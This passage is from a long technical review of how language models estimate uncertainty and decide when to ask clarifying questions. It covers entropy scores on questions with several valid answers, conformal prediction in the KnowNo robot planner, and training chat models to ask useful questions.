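Suppose a model is asked to name any desert animal. It gives each of four right answers a probability of 0.24 and one wrong answer the remaining 0.04. The entropy of this distribution is about 1.50 nats. On a trivia question with one right answer, the same model gives that answer a probability of 0.55 and each of three wrong answers 0.15, for an entropy of about 1.18 nats. A system that withholds high-entropy answers first would withhold the desert animal before the trivia answer, although the animal is right 96% of the time and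 the trivia answer only 55%.

Sequence probability has the same flaw. A desert animal with a probability of 0.24 scores 1.43, while the most likely trivia answer scores 0.60. If a model gives equal probabilities to N equally good answers, each one scores ln N, no matter how well the model knows the subject.

Unclear questions cause the opposite error. Suppose half the people who ask "Which side won the war?" mean one war and half mean another, but the model gives the winner of one war a probability of 0.9 and the winner of the other 0.1. The entropy is only 0.33 nats, far lower than for the desert animal or the trivia question, yet the model's usual answer is right for half of the users. In the experiment, answers to unclear questions generally looked more certain than wrong answers to clear ones, but not more than right answers. A threshold that catches most wrong answers would therefore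 miss many cases where the model should have asked for clarification.

Moving the threshold doesn't solve this. A stricter threshold catches more unclear questions but also withholds more good answers to questions that have several.

### Why the scores work on trivia

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why such scores do well on trivia and why that success doesn't carry over to questions with several valid answers. The paper calls these questions "ambiguous" even when their meaning is clear.

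Let p be the model's probabilities for the possible answers and p* the true ones. The total uncertainty splits into two parts:

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how poorly p predicts answers drawn from p*. H(p*) is the spread among the true answers, which learning cannot reduce. KL(p*‖p) is the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, which learning can reduce.

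When there is only one right answer, H(p*) is zero and the gap is −ln p(right answer). High entropy means that no answer has a high probability, including the right one, so the gap must be large. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a small gap, because the model could be confident in a wrong answer. But a model that does well on average can't be confidently wrong very often, so its entropy has to track its ignorance fairly closely.

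When a question has several valid answers, a score based only on the model's probabilities can't reliably indicate the gap between those probabilities and the true distribution. Suppose a model gives four answers a probability of 0.25 each. The gap is zero if all four are valid and equally common, but ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, if only one is valid. The score is the same in both cases because the model's probabilities are the same. Tomov and colleagues prove that this problem arises for every set of probabilities over any number of answers K. The true distribution might match the model's exactly, or it might consist entirely of the answer the model considers least likely. That answer has a probability of at most 1/K, so the gap is then at least ln K.

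Using several models doesn't solve the problem. A common method treats disagreement among models as a sign of ignorance. If a question has three equally valid answers and each of three models gives a different one with full confidence, the method gives the highest possible score for ignorance, even though the average of the models' predictions exactly matches the true distribution of answers.

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues estimated true answer frequencies from Wikipedia. For a question asking for one component of the fire triangle, the counts gave 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. They then measured how often a confidence score correctly identified which of two questions had the larger gap between the model's answer probabilities and the estimated frequencies. Chance is 0.5. For Gemma 3 12B, semantic entropy scored 0.91 on ordinary trivia, 0.66 on AmbigQA and 0.55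 on questions from MAQA. Small networks trained on the models' internal states did little better than the other scores.

These results are worse than those in *Why Don't You Know?*, mainly because the studies measured different things. A model that answers "heat" every time is never wrong for a user who wants one component of the fire triangle. By Tomov and colleagues' measure, its gap is infinite, because it gives no probability to fuel or oxygen. The near-random results therefore show that the scores don't indicate how closely a model matches the frequencies in Wikipedia. Predicting whether an answer is right is easier, and on that task the scores were much weaker than on trivia but still clearly better than chance.

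But the impossibility argument also applies to correctness. If a model gives four answers a probability of 0.25 each, it is right every time when all four are valid and a quarter of the time when only one is. Distinguishing these cases requires information beyond the probabilities, and the wording of the question is an obvious source.

### Ten identical programs

In programming, researchers can test directly whether repeated answers reveal an unclear request, because they can run two programs and see whether they behave differently. ClarifyGPT generates several programs from a description and asks the user a question if the programs behave differently. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tests the assumption behind such tools that an unclear description leads to different programs.

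One study used 378 short Python tasks from a benchmark called MBPP, each in an ambiguous, an incomplete and a contradictory version. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 32B wrote programs for each version. With ten samples per task, all of a model's programs behaved alike on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and version. With 25 samples, they still all behaved alike on 23.8% to 61.6%. A system that asks a question only when its programs behave differently would have asked nothing about those tasks.

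Agreement among the programs is harmless if they do what the user wanted. But on 23% to 55% of the underspecified tasks, the programs all behaved the same way and were all wrong, compared with roughly 10% of tasks with the original descriptions.

"Wrong" here means that the program failed the benchmark's tests, which is sometimes a harsh standard. One original task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The models consistently returned the largest number, but the tests accepted only the largest whole number. Many programmers would have made the same choice as the models. Still, the example supports Richter and Papadakis's main point that agreement among a model's repeated answers shows it has settled on one reading of the request, which may not be the user's.

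Ten samples are also weak evidence about the model. If 26% of a model's programs behaved differently from the rest, ten samples would include none of them about 5% of the time. If only 1% behaved differently, it would take about 300 samples per task to have the same 5% chance of missing them all. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost more than $391 for one pass through the 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even 300 samples would show only what the model tends to write.

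They also ran the whole process with GPT-4.1-mini and a simulated user who knew the intended program. Clarifying questions raised the share of correct programs on the ambiguous tasks from 36.4% to 51.3%, but the share was 75.8% with the original descriptions. On 23% of the ambiguous tasks, the system returned a wrong program without asking anything. Some of its questions were also irrelevant, because it built them from differences among its own programs. For example, if two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the system will ask about empty lists.

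On another benchmark, HumanEval, clarification brought the result to within 1.2 points of the original. HumanEval's descriptions include sample inputs and outputs, which partly make up for what the text omits. Including an example in the request may therefore help as much as asking a clarifying question afterwards.

On average, programs for underspecified tasks were 2.79 times as inconsistent as those for the original tasks, so a system can still reasonably ask a clarifying question when its answers disagree. But it shouldn't take agreement as a reason not to ask.

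### Adding up the valid answers

One simple fix for the desert-animal example is to add up the probabilities of all the right answers. Four answers at 0.24 give 0.96, which is how often the model is right. Wang and Ni (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, developed a method along these lines. They first tested 15 existing ways of estimating confidence on 12,000 factual questions with varying numbers of right answers. As that number rose, models were right more often, but their estimated confidence fell. This mismatch was again worse in larger models.

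The paper's own method asks the model the same question repeatedly and combines the confidence of several high-probability answers. It was the best calibrated method on a mix of questions with different numbers of right answers, and it remained well calibrated on questions with only one.

The system doesn't know which answers are valid. If it added up the probabilities of all the answers to the trivia question, 0.55 and three times 0.15, it would report 100% confidence in an answer that is right 55% of the time. Counting only answers with a probability of at least 0.2 would fix this example, but no cutoff works every time. Suppose a model is evenly split between Elsa and Anna when asked to name a princess in *Frozen*. Both are right, so the sum is correct. If it is evenly split between 1912 and 1913 as the year the *Titanic* sank, only one is right and the sum is twice as high as it should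 be. Wang and Ni's results suggest that such cases don't ruin calibration overall, but they can still mislead individual users.

Adding up the confidence scores of different answers is also wrong when the question is unclear. If a question could refer to either of two wars and the model names the winner of each, the sum makes the system more confident when it should ask which war the user means.

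A model can avoid some of this by giving all the answers it knows. Yang, Yoo and Lee had models list every right answer to the questions in MAQA, so the models did not have to split probability among them. According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, entropy and consistency still reflected the models' uncertainty well in that test. A system can also return a set of answers with a guaranteed error rate, as the robot planner in the next section does.

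### Measuring uncertainty about what the user means

IntentSim, a method from Zhang and Choi's *Clarify When Necessary* (2025), directly estimates how uncertain the user's meaning is. The model writes a clarifying question, then generates several replies that a user might give. The method groups replies with the same meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups.

For the question about the war, two of five simulated users might reply with the Second World War, two with the American Civil War and one with the First World War. The entropy is about 1.05 nats, which is a reason to ask a clarifying question. For the desert animal, all five might reply that any animal will do. The entropy is then zero, no matter how many animals the model could name. IntentSim thus avoids the error that makes ordinary entropy misleading on questions with several right answers.

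When Zhang and Choi let a system ask clarifying questions about only 10% of cases, choosing those cases with IntentSim gave about twice the benefit of choosing them at random.

The method depends on the model's ability to simulate users who mean different things. A model that always assumes the Second World War may also simulate only users who mean that war, and the entropy would again be zero. Richter and Papadakis's results make this a serious concern, although they tested programs, not simulated replies. The estimate may also vary between models. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), a later paper that cites Zhang and Choi, is about estimating model-dependent ambiguity.

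### Treating ambiguous questions separately

Staliūnaitė and colleagues leave the existing scores as they are and change how a system interprets them. They train one small network to estimate the probability a that a question is ambiguous. Two others predict whether the model's answer is wrong, one for clear questions and one for ambiguous ones. The system then blends their predictions:

error estimate = (1 − a) × E_clear + a × E_ambiguous

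A high entropy can thus count heavily against an answer to a clear question and much less against an answer to an ambiguous one.

With Qwen3 14B, this raised the PRR of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA, a standard trivia set. The gains were smaller for a predictor that already combined all six tested scores, from 0.555 to 0.571 on AmbigQA and from 0.787 to 0.795 on TriviaQA.

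The network that detects ambiguity is weak, scoring about 0.61 to 0.73 at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet its estimates often improved error prediction more than the true labels did. Staliūnaitė and colleagues think this is because a probability carries more information than a yes or no. But the estimates probably also bring in other information that helps predict errors, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with ambiguity. On TriviaQA, the PRR of one score based on repeated prompting rose from 0.204 to 0.568 with the estimated labels but fell slightly, to 0.196, with the true ones. The researchers also tuned their networks on the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they used to report the results, so the figures may be better than they would be on new questions.

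One of their examples shows the limits of predicting errors. The question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two accepted answers, 256 for the total number of levels and 21 for the levels before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor using semantic entropy alone estimated a 73.8% chance of error. A second version of their method, which adjusts the error estimate directly for ambiguity, estimated 0.0%. The second estimate is clearly better if either number counts as right, but a user who wanted the other number would still get a wrong answer. A system relying on this estimate would have no reason to ask which number the user wanted or to say which levels it had counted.

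### Separating the causes

These studies mostly conclude that a single number can't measure every kind of uncertainty. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* proposes separate measures for input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and the randomness from sampling the model's output. A developer could reduce that randomness by changing a setting.

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) has a second model read several answers to the same question and identify why they differ. In its example about Canada's prime minister in 1920, some answers name Robert Borden, who held the office until July of that year, and mention when he left. The answers differ because they interpret "in 1920" differently, so the problem is an unclear question rather than missing knowledge. A consistency score would show only that the answers disagree. Like a consistency score, though, this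 method needs answers that differ, so it would have nothing to diagnose in Richter and Papadakis's ten identical programs.

In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) used more than 3,500 questions from six datasets to test whether models can identify the cause of their own uncertainty. The aim was to help a system choose between actions such as asking for clarification and calling an external tool. Even leading models struggled to tell whether their uncertainty came from the question or from their own limits, and high accuracy did not guarantee that a model could do so. The skill seems trainable. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, made two small Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters better at identifying the source of their uncertainty without reducing their accuracy.

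## A robot planner that asks when more than one action looks right

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a robot planner that asks a person for help when more than one action still looks plausible after a statistical check. In the paper's example, someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

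The check, conformal prediction, turns a model's confidence scores into a prediction set, a set of candidate outputs built to contain a right one with a chosen probability. The method is older than language models, but as far as Ren and colleagues knew, nobody had used it for planning with one before. The method's main attraction is that it works even if the scores are badly calibrated, as raw confidence scores often are.

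### How the planner decides to ask

KnowNo gives a language model the instruction and a description of the scene, and the model generates four different next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and prompts the model for the letter of the right one. The probability the model assigns to each letter is its confidence in that option, written f. Comparing single letters keeps long options from looking unlikely because of their length.

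The rest of the procedure is simple arithmetic:

1. The developer collects n example scenes and labels the right option in each.
2. Each example gets the score 1 − f, where f is the model's confidence in the right option. A high score means that the model gave the right option little probability.
3. The developer chooses an error rate ε. The threshold q is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up.
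4. In a new scene, the prediction set holds every option with f of at least 1 − q.
5. If the set holds exactly one option, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

Suppose there are 19 examples and the developer accepts an error rate of 0.1. Then (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.75, an option needs a confidence of at least 0.25 to enter the set. If the options in a new scene have confidences of 0.48, 0.41 and 0.11, the first two qualify and the robot asks. If the confidences are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, only the first option qualifies and the robot acts.

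The 90% comes from ranking the scores. The right option in the new scene also has a score, although the robot doesn't know it. If the new scene is of the same kind as the 19 examples, that score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 scores are sorted. The probability that it takes one of the lowest 18 places is 18/20, or 90%. In that case it is no larger than q, so the right option is in the set.

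The same counting shows that the method needs at least nine examples for a 90% target. With eight examples and an error rate of 0.1, the formula requires the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the system has to keep every option and always ask.

### What the guarantee covers

The ranking argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A poor model gives right options low confidence, so q rises, the sets grow and the robot asks more questions. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced Google's PaLM-2L with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E whatever the options were. With a target of 85%, the robot reached the right plan 87% of the time with both models, but it needed help on 86% of tasks with GPT-3.5 and 67% with PaLM-2L.

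The argument requires the examples and the new scene to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally probable. Independent random draws from the same source meet this condition, but it may fail when the examples come from one kitchen and the new scene comes from another.

The guarantee is also an average over scenes. Suppose 80% of instructions are clear, and the prediction set always contains the right option for those but only half the time for the other 20%. The average is the guaranteed 90%, but the set contains the right option much less often for a person who mostly gives unclear instructions.

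The target success rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 19 examples, about one set in twelve would give a true success rate below 80% by chance. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a slightly stricter threshold, so that the target holds for 99% of the calibration sets they could have drawn. Labelling 400 examples took them about an hour and a half for single actions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

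Even when the set of options includes a right one, the robot will finish the task only if the text describes every relevant object, the robot can carry out the action, and the person answers correctly. If the robot asked on 67% of tasks and the person chose wrongly once in every 20 questions, about 3% of tasks would fail because of wrong answers alone.

The errors permitted under the error rate ε can also differ in severity, though each counts equally as a failure. If the set holds several options and all are wrong, the robot asks and the person can stop it, but if the set holds a single wrong option, the robot acts without asking.

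In a task with several steps, each action changes the scenes that follow, so KnowNo treats the whole sequence as one calibration example. It scores the sequence by the model's lowest confidence in any right step. If the right actions in a three-step task had confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, the sequence would score 0.6. One threshold then applies at every step, and the guarantee covers the complete plan. If a developer calibrated each step separately to 90%, three independent steps would all succeed only about 73% of the time.

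### When either option will do

If a Coke and a Sprite are on the table, either may satisfy a request for a soda. For such scenes, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the acceptable option the model is most confident in. The resulting set of options includes at least one acceptable one with the chosen probability.

This changes the threshold but not the rule for asking. If the Coke scores 0.48, the Sprite scores 0.41 and the cut-off is 0.25, both are in the set and the robot asks which one to bring, even if the person wanted any soda.

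The same two numbers could come from a scene where the robot needs to ask. If someone says "Put the Coke in the drawer" and there are two drawers, the person may well have one of them in mind. The robot can choose either soda because both satisfy the request, but it needs to ask about the drawer because each one is right under a different interpretation. KnowNo asks in both cases, since it asks whenever the set contains two actions.

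The microwave example fits neither description well. Only the plastic bowl is safe to heat, so the request has one sensible interpretation, and most people would carry it out without asking. The model's uncertainty looks more like a knowledge gap about metal and microwaves. Asking still prevents the fire, but a model without that gap would avoid it without needing to ask.

As with the desert animals, equally good options split the model's confidence, just as competing interpretations do. A system could distinguish the two cases by estimating how likely each option is to be acceptable, and those probabilities can add up to more than 1. If a Coke would satisfy 95% of the people who ask for a soda and a Sprite 90%, the robot should bring the Coke. It should ask which drawer the person means if each one is right for half the people who mention "the drawer".

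Like the fixed thresholds that Dong and colleagues criticize, KnowNo's rule does not account for how serious a mistake would be. It uses the same ε for putting a can in the wrong drawer as for putting a metal bowl in the microwave.

In long tasks, KnowNo's guarantee applies only if the person, when asked, chooses the acceptable option in which the model has the most confidence, because the developer calibrated on sequences of those choices. KnowNo therefore lists the options in order of confidence and asks the person to take the highest acceptable one. If the robot has to pick up three blocks in any order and the person picks an acceptable block lower on the list, the guarantee no longer applies.

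### How often the robot asked

Ren and colleagues mainly compared KnowNo with a method they call Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence until their total exceeds the target. With options at 0.48, 0.41 and 0.11 and a target of 90%, the first two total only 0.89, so Simple Set includes all three. Simple Set has no guarantee, because the confidences may be wrong.

In the first tests, a simulated robot arm moved blocks and bowls. The instructions were vague about the object ("receptacle"), the number ("a few blocks") or the position ("next to the green bowl"). Each method had 200 trials per type of vagueness, and KnowNo came closest overall to the target success rate of 85%. It needed less help than Simple Set, and the difference was largest for the vaguest instructions, at up to 24% for some success rates.

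Two further tests used physical robots. In one, an arm sorted toy food by a simulated person's tastes, which the instructions only partly revealed. In the other, a mobile robot fetched, stored and threw away objects in an office kitchen.

| Test and method | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, Simple Set | 58% | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
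| Sorting food, no help | none | 41% | 38% | none |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 76% | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | none | 62% | 51% | none |

The targets for Simple Set are lower because the researchers adjusted them until both methods chose the right plan equally often. At those settings, KnowNo needed help 14 percentage points less often in both tests. With a target of 75%, Simple Set would have asked for help on 87% of the steps in the sorting task.

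In the kitchen, the robot had the right plan 87% of the time but finished only 76% of the tasks, short of the 85% target. The guarantee applies to the plan and assumes the robot can carry it out.

The robot also asked for help often, at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. These rates are a poor guide to an ordinary home, because the researchers deliberately filled the tests with unclear instructions. For comparison, *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which clarifications made up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of exchanges where one person instructs another.

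The researchers also designed the tests to meet the guarantee's main condition. They drew the calibration and test scenes at random from the same collection of possible scenes, and assumed that the person helped faithfully. The results confirm that the method works under those conditions, but they don't show that a home would meet them.

### Later robot planners

In a later paper, *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) tried to reduce the number of questions by training a small language model, Gemma3-1B, to produce smaller prediction sets. Ordinary training rewards the model for giving the right action a high probability. *CoFineLLM* adds a penalty when the set contains other actions besides the right one. The penalty doesn't apply when the right action is missing, so that the model learns to include the right action before it learns to exclude others.

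They tested it on missions in a simulated grid world, such as putting a yellow ball next to a red key. Before training, the model asked for help at every step. With a target of 95%, it asked at 12.7% of steps after ordinary training and 9.7% after training with the new method. The robot planned 49.8% of missions without any help under the new method, compared with 41.2% under ordinary training, and both versions produced correct plans for 98.7% of missions. The advantage was smaller at a stricter target of 96%, where the new method reduced requests for help from 14.4% of steps to 13.3%.

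Most of these missions sound clear, so the person was mainly making up for the model's poor planning, not explaining what they wanted. Training can remove the questions that poor planning causes, but not the need to ask a stranger which of two drawers they mean.

Ivanova and colleagues tested whether robot planners that use conformal methods ask questions at the right moments. They wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, with a clear and an unclear version in each pair, and sorted the unclear ones by the kind of knowledge needed to resolve them. Of these, 42% depended on the person's preferences, such as whether they want their coffee in a glass mug or a ceramic one. Common sense would settle another 42.5%, and the remaining 15.5% required safety knowledge, such as which plates can go in a microwave.

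The researchers wanted the robot to ask about every preference but to limit its questions about common sense and safety. It shouldn't ask whether to wash vegetables before making a salad, for example, because someone who wants them unwashed can be expected to say so. The researchers were more willing to accept an obvious question if it was about safety.

KnowNo and two other conformal methods struggled on these tasks with four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that a language model's probabilities are probably a poor measure of this kind of uncertainty. Those models are old, and newer ones may be more accurate about kitchens. But even with a better model, the guarantee would not prevent the problem, because it only ensures that the set contains a right option. A robot could meet its target and still ask about the vegetables but guess about the mug.

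The researchers' standard is also debatable. Many people don't care which mug their coffee comes in, so a robot that asks about every preference would often ask when it could pick any of the options itself.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. The robot generates several possible movements and predicts the result of each. One model describes these results in words, and a second model, which handles both images and text, compares them with the instruction. The second model can also choose "none of the above".

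If the prediction set contains one movement, the robot performs it. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person wants. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over and show it the movement, then learns from the demonstration. This separates a question that takes a few seconds to answer from a request for much more work. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous scenes over earlier methods that did not calibrate the model's choice.

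Yuan and colleagues also calibrate differently from KnowNo when several options are acceptable. Suppose an example has two acceptable options, with confidences of 0.55 and 0.30. KnowNo subtracts the higher confidence from 1 and records a score of 0.45, while Yuan and colleagues subtract the lower one and record 0.70. Higher scores raise the threshold q, which lets more options into the set. KnowNo's set should contain at least one acceptable option, while theirs should contain all of them.

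The larger set is safer when the person has a preference they haven't stated. If someone asks the robot to put a block in a hole without saying which, a set with both holes makes the robot ask, while a set with only the left hole makes it guess. But if the person would be happy with either hole, the larger set makes the robot ask an unnecessary question. The choice between the two ways of calibrating therefore depends on whether people who make unclear requests usually have a preference, which can't be determined from the confidence scores alone.

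### Chatbots and open-ended answers

A chatbot can use the same mathematics to decide when to stop asking. In an experiment in *Conf-Gen* (2026), a language model rates how ambiguous the user's question is, and the chatbot either answers or asks for one more piece of information. Calibration sets the rating at which the chatbot may answer, which guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the question is no longer ambiguous by then.

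The method met its targets on ClariQ, a dataset of questions and clarifications, and higher targets required more clarification. The guarantee limits how often the chatbot answers too early but not how often it asks unnecessary questions, so a chatbot that questioned every user at length would satisfy it.

Open-ended answers cause a more basic problem, because there is no complete list of options. A system can only build its set from answers that the model generates. If the right answer isn't among them, it won't be in the set, whatever the threshold.

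In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) tested CAELUM, a method that has a model restate a question in five ways, generate ten answers to each version and group the 50 answers by meaning. The tests used 2,104 questions from six datasets and five models with roughly 4 to 32 billion parameters. The resulting answer sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, but did so only 65% of the time on average.

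The sets fell short mostly because the model often never generated the right answer. On SimpleQA, a dataset of factual questions, Qwen3-8B generated the right answer at least once for 36.7% of the test questions, and its sets contained the right answer for the same percentage. A larger model helped only a little. Across all six datasets, Qwen3-32B produced a matching answer for 66.0% of questions, compared with 61.1% for Qwen3-8B.

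Azizi also trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the model would generate the right answer. For questions that passed this filter, the sets contained the right answer 74% of the time, which is better but still far from 90%.

KnowNo avoids this ceiling with its fifth option, "an option not listed here". When the right action isn't on the list, this option is correct, and the person supplies the action. A system without a person to consult can at least warn that the answer may be missing. Azizi reached a 92% success rate by counting a warning as a success when the answer really was missing. But the warning appeared on 46% of questions, and the answer was missing in only 57% of those cases.

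*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) uses a similar label for everything the model hasn't generated. It notes that a large set without the label can be more informative than a small set with it, because the label admits almost any answer. In Azizi's comparison, that method's calibration step added such a label to 85% of questions, which makes the label nearly useless for deciding when to trust the answers.

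CAELUM was also meant to indicate why a set is large. "What is the capital of South Africa?" has three valid answers, depending on the branch of government. If different restatements of a question lead to different answers, the question is probably unclear. The model probably lacks the knowledge if its answers to a single restatement vary. But the measure of unclear questions scored only 0.53 to 0.63 at recognising questions that people had labelled ambiguous, where 0.5 is chance.

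### When the tasks or the users change

All these guarantees weaken when new requests differ from the calibration examples. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that this happens very often and that the sets can then be misleading. They look the same as before but contain the right answer less often than guaranteed.

*C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on conformal methods for training language models, gives a limit on the damage:

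coverage ≥ 1 − ε − d − 1/(n + 1)

Coverage is the probability that the set contains a right answer. The distance d is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. Suppose a robot has a 90% coverage target and 400 calibration examples, and one in five new requests is of a kind that never came up before. If the other requests are distributed as before, d is 0.2 and coverage could fall to about 70%.

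The formula is hard to use in advance because a developer rarely knows d. It is also pessimistic. In one test from the same paper, the researchers calibrated a model on school mathematics problems and then gave it graduate-level science questions. Coverage stayed well above the limit, but when conditions change that much, the limit can be so low that exceeding it means little.

Results with robots are mixed, but Wang and colleagues' planner exceeded its target of 95% correct plans in a new setting without recalibration. They moved it from a grid with keys, balls and boxes to a smaller one with a different layout and with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. It produced correct plans for 98.1% of 80 missions, which were of the same four types as before.

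*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a warning system calibrated to miss 5% of failures by a robot that could start in either half of a room. When a quarter of the calibration runs started in the upper half, the miss rate stayed near 5% even if that half became much more common later, but it was far higher when no calibration runs started there. For a household robot, this suggests that including each kind of request in the calibration data matters more than getting the proportions right.

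Developers can also adjust the calibration. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration examples whose text resembles the new request. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, its prediction sets contained the right answer more reliably than standard ones when the subject changed.

Weighting by similarity is less promising when the user changes, because it can't detect when two people mean different things by the same words. Suppose a robot learns a threshold of 0.25 in a home where "the drawer" nearly always means the top one. The model gives the top drawer 0.75 and the bottom drawer 0.20, so only the top drawer passes the threshold and the robot acts without asking. If the next owner always means the bottom drawer, the robot will open the wrong one every time and still won't ask.

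The tests under new conditions described here changed the rooms, objects or subjects but not the people giving the instructions. Ren and colleagues imagined a robot collecting its calibration data from the person it will serve, who would reveal their true intentions as it did so. The examples would then match the user, but at the speed the researchers reported, a new owner would need an hour and a half to label 400 single actions.

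## Training chat models to ask useful questions

KnowNo uses a separate calculation to determine when to ask for help. An ordinary chat model has no such mechanism, so how often it asks depends on its training. Standard training seems to discourage questions, and researchers have tried several ways of rewarding models for asking good ones.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. The models answered the questions and, in a separate setting, judged whether each one was ambiguous. Su and Cardie also used GPT-5-nano to check how often the models' answers included a clarifying question. The table shows results for six of the models.

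| Model | Judged ambiguous questions ambiguous | Judged clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

Nine of the ten models recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions, yet none asked about more than 4.9% of them.

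Some of the models were worse at recognising ambiguity than this suggests. Qwen2.5-14B judged nearly as many clear questions as ambiguous ones to be ambiguous, so its judgement was almost worthless. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could tell the two apart to some extent, with a difference of about 24 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so for slightly more of the clear questions (5.4%) than the ambiguous ones. Training therefore has to make models ask more often and choose better when to ask.

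The prompt in the first setting told the models to answer, which probably lowered the rates. The models are also old, and newer ones may ask more.

Giving the models Wikipedia passages made them more accurate but even less likely to ask clarifying questions. With the passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification on only 0.3% of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie give the example "Who played Annie?", which is ambiguous because different actresses starred in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. A passage about one of the films gives the model an answer but doesn't show which film the user meant.

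### Judging a reply by what follows it

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, offer a speculative explanation for why chat models often guess what a user means instead of asking. Developers commonly train these models on human preferences, which they collect by showing raters a conversation and several possible next replies. The raters never see what a clarifying question would have led to, so it looks incomplete beside a full answer, even if that answer relies on a guess.

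Their remedy is to judge a reply by the outcome one exchange later. For the question about Annie, it would work like this:

1. The researchers create one simulated user for each recorded answer, so here there are three users who each expect a different actress.
2. The model generates six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question, and a model answers again using that reply.
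4. Each of the seven candidates gets a score equal to the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. Naming one actress scores 1/3, while asking which version the user means can score 3/3.
5. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins. Asking whether the user means the film or the stage musical would score at most 1/3, because all three users would reply "the film", so it would lose to naming an actress.
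6. The model trains on pairs of candidates and learns to prefer the one that ranks higher.

The researchers measured the results with F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it gives. Llama 3 8B scored 24.8 out of 100 when it always answered directly and 31.5 after ordinary training on examples of clarifying questions. Further training with a standard reward model, which scores single replies, left it at 30.9, while training on later outcomes raised it to 36.5. This shows that later outcomes are a better guide to which question to ask than scores for single replies. The comparison doesn't test whether human raters prefer direct answers over clarifying questions, because the reward model only ranked questions against one another.

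The model that scored 36.5 always asks a clarifying question. A version that could choose between asking and answering asked 57% of the time and scored 29.1. With Llama 2, the version that could choose matched the human labels of ambiguous and clear questions only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random. It was better at recognising when a direct answer would be right (61.9% accuracy against 55.4%).

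Asking also helped on clear questions, where F1 rose from 31.2 to 42.9 for Llama 3. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions are useful more generally. But their simulated users knew the right answer, while real users mostly ask factual questions because they don't know it. They discarded simulated replies that contained the answer word for word, but a reply could still include a strong hint.

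The training data encourages this kind of question. In half of the examples, the possible answers were a small model's guesses, and GPT-4 wrote a question to find out which one the user expected. If the guesses differ because the small model lacks the knowledge to answer, the question treats that gap as ambiguity in the user's request.

The scoring also favours asking in two ways. It penalises the burden of a question only in a tie, and it treats every recorded answer as equally likely. In the Rochester example, a direct answer about New York would satisfy 90% of users but score only 1/2, because there is one simulated user for each city.

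Even a good question helps only if the model can use the reply. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) separates asking a question from answering after the clarification, and concludes that the latter remains the bottleneck.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

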